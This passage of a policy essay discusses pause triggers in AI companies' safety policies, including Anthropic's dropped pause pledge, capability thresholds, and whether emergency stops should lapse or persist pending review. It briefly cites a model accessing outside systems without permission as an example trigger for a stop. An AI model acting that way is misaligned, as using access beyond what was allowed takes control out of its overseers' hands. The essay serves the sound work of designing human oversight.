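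AI companies have more direct experience with *pre-agreed triggers*, which commit them to act when a model crosses a set threshold. That experience is discouraging. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that, in the first version of its policy, Anthropic committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. The company dropped the pledge in February 2026, before any such pause. One executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A trigger saves approval time only while the company that set it cannot easily remove it.

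Thresholds are also hard to define. One threshold in Anthropic's current policy is a doubling of the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due to automated research. If effective computing power normally increases ninefold a year, the threshold is an 81-fold increase in a year. A company that waited for a full year of data would not notice the acceleration until it had lasted a year. An event that staff can recognise within minutes, like a model accessing outside systems without permission, makes a better trigger for an emergency stop. OpenAI's pause in August followed such an event, although the company has not described the pause as automatic.

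Anthropic's policy keeps another kind of trigger, under which some commitments apply only if the company can be confident that its competitors are doing the same. This addresses the fear of pausing alone, but it could also leave every company waiting for proof about the others. The trigger therefore works only if someone, perhaps the new auditors, can supply that proof.

Seeking approval afterwards suits decisions to pause an AI system better than decisions to release one. In the earlier calculation about emergency decrees, acting first and seeking approval later was the better choice when a mistake was quick to undo, and a pause of a few days usually is. The constitutions of Spain and Italy provide a precedent. At the Houston hospital, however, cardiologists cancelled very few of the false alarms, so later review may not correct many mistakes. Leaders reviewing a pause might be much quicker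 to cancel it, because every day of it costs them money.

The default after the first few days then matters. If the stop lapses unless someone confirms it, a single false alarm does little damage, but leaders who would rather not look closely at the danger can let the time run out. If the stop continues until someone ends it, leaders have to decide. One compromise is to keep the run paused until a senior person other than its manager has read the evidence and approved a restart in writing. This requires only one person's approval, so it need not take long, and it records who judged the run safe.
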